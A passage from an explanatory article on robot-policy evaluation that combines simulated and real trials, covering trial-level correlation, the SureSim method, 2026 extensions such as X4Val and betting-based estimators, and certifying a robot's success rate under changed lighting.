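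Simulated and real results can correlate perfectly when averaged by condition but only weakly trial by trial. In an invented example, a policy succeeds in 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of attempts under five kinds of lighting, and the simulator gives the same five rates. The correlation between the condition averages is 1. Within each kind of lighting, however, successes are random and independent between simulation and reality. The variance between the five rates is 0.02 and the variance of single outcomes is 0.24, so the trial-level correlation is 0.02/0.24, or 0.08. Even with the best weight on the simulated results, 40 real trials combined with simulation give only as much precision as 40.3 real trials alone.

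If the correlation between the averages were 0.9 and the spread of rates were the same, the saving would be even smaller. A high correlation between averages shows that the simulator can predict which conditions are hard, but to save many real trials, it also has to predict which attempts will fail within a condition.

No simulator can do this perfectly, because a real robot does not always repeat its results, as Cowling's accidentally repeated trials showed. Averaging several simulated attempts for each real one removes some of the noise. Badithela and colleagues ran 20 simulated attempts from points within a 2 cm square around the real starting point, using the same random seed in simulation and reality. In the lighting example, replacing each simulated outcome with the average of very many attempts would raise the value of 40 real trials from 40.3 to 43.6. But the engineer could get the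 same gain without a simulator by running eight real trials under each of the five kinds of lighting.

Better calibration might raise the trial-level correlation, but agreement between averages would not prove that it had. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports that briefly training the policies in the simulator raised the average rank correlation with real results from 0.70 to 0.875. Those ranks come from success rates averaged over tasks and attempts, so we don't know how the training would affect the number of real trials needed.

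### Extensions and criticism in 2026

Pairing is difficult in practice because someone has to measure each real scene and rebuild it in the simulator. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by training a network to predict a trial's result from a description of the scene, such as features of the first camera image. The training data can come from simulators, older policies or other regions. The network's predictions replace the simulated scores, and real trials correct them as before.

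A block-stacking test used 5,000 simulated trials of one policy, 100 real trials of another, and photographs of 200 real block arrangements on which the robot was not run. The method gave a less variable estimate of the real policy's success rate than the 100 real trials alone. The simulated policy can differ from the real one because the correction removes any bias in the predictions, provided the trials used for the correction did not also train the network.

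The largest reduction in variance, 38.4%, came from a driving experiment with 200 tests of the newest policy. It made the results as precise as about 325 tests would otherwise be, but the 200 tests were simulated drives used in place of real ones. Luo and colleagues also calculate their intervals with a large-sample approximation, so these lack SureSim's guarantee for small samples.

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, object that methods of this kind cannot turn abundant simulation into a proportional gain in precision. The table for 40 real trials supports this. Their alternative uses simulators to bet on whether the next real result will fall above or below the running average, and gives real results with larger bets more weight. The weighted average has a smaller expected squared error than the plain one only if the weights reduce variance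 by more than the square of any bias they introduce. That possible bias makes the method harder to defend in a certificate than SureSim, which has no such bias if its sampling assumptions hold.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) tries to make each real trial more informative. It uses a statistical model to choose which combinations of camera viewpoint, table height and object position to test within a limit of 100 real trials. Trials chosen this way are not a simple random sample, so an engineer would have to correct for how they were chosen before using them in SureSim's formula.

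### Certifying a robot under changed lighting

SureSim's guarantee requires all scenes, real and simulated, to be independent random draws from the population the claim is about, and the paired trials to be a random selection from those scenes. This matters in the π0 experiment, where the extra simulated objects scored 0.772 on average, while the simulated copies of the real objects scored 0.820. Putting these averages into the formula gives an estimate of about 0.78, although the average real score was 0.825.

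This adjustment is legitimate if both sets of objects are random samples of kitchen items. If the extra objects are harder, the adjustment is wrong, and the paired trials cannot reveal the error because they measure only the difference between simulation and reality for the same object. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume the two sets were comparable.

Suppose an engineer wants to certify a robot for an office building. The population could be every combination of room and working hour. The engineer draws 1,040 combinations at random, records the light in each, reproduces them all in the simulator and picks 40 at random for paired trials. The resulting interval applies to average success across the building's rooms and working hours, even if the rendered light is unrealistic.

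Now suppose all 40 real trials take place under ceiling lamps, where the policy succeeds in 90% of simulated attempts and 88% of real ones. It succeeds in 85% of simulated attempts in low sun, so the engineer subtracts 2 points and certifies 83%. If glare in the real camera cuts success to 40%, the engineer won't find out from the paired trials, because none of them took place in low sun. Adding simulated trials would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

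A random sample can miss low sun too. If low sun occurs in 2% of working hours, 40 random draws will miss it about 45% of the time. The guarantee still covers the building's average, but a guarantee about low sun needs a separate random sample of paired trials in low sun. Neither guarantee covers lighting outside the population sampled, like the unlisted conditions in the road accidents.

The SureSim experiments did not test changed lighting on the real arm. The team adjusted the simulated lights until the policy scored as high as possible, which is reasonable for matching one laboratory but could hide a sensitivity to light. They separately compared π0 under two simulated lighting set-ups and found a trial-level correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.59 between simulation and reality for the same four starting positions. Changing the simulated lighting therefore altered the results much less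 than moving to a real robot did.

The engineer needs paired trials in the nominal condition and the changed light to certify a drop. Suppose both success rates are near 60% and simulation agrees with reality in 80% of pairs. Measuring the drop to within 10 percentage points would take about 370 real trials without a simulator, or about 240 with unlimited simulated trials and the best weight.
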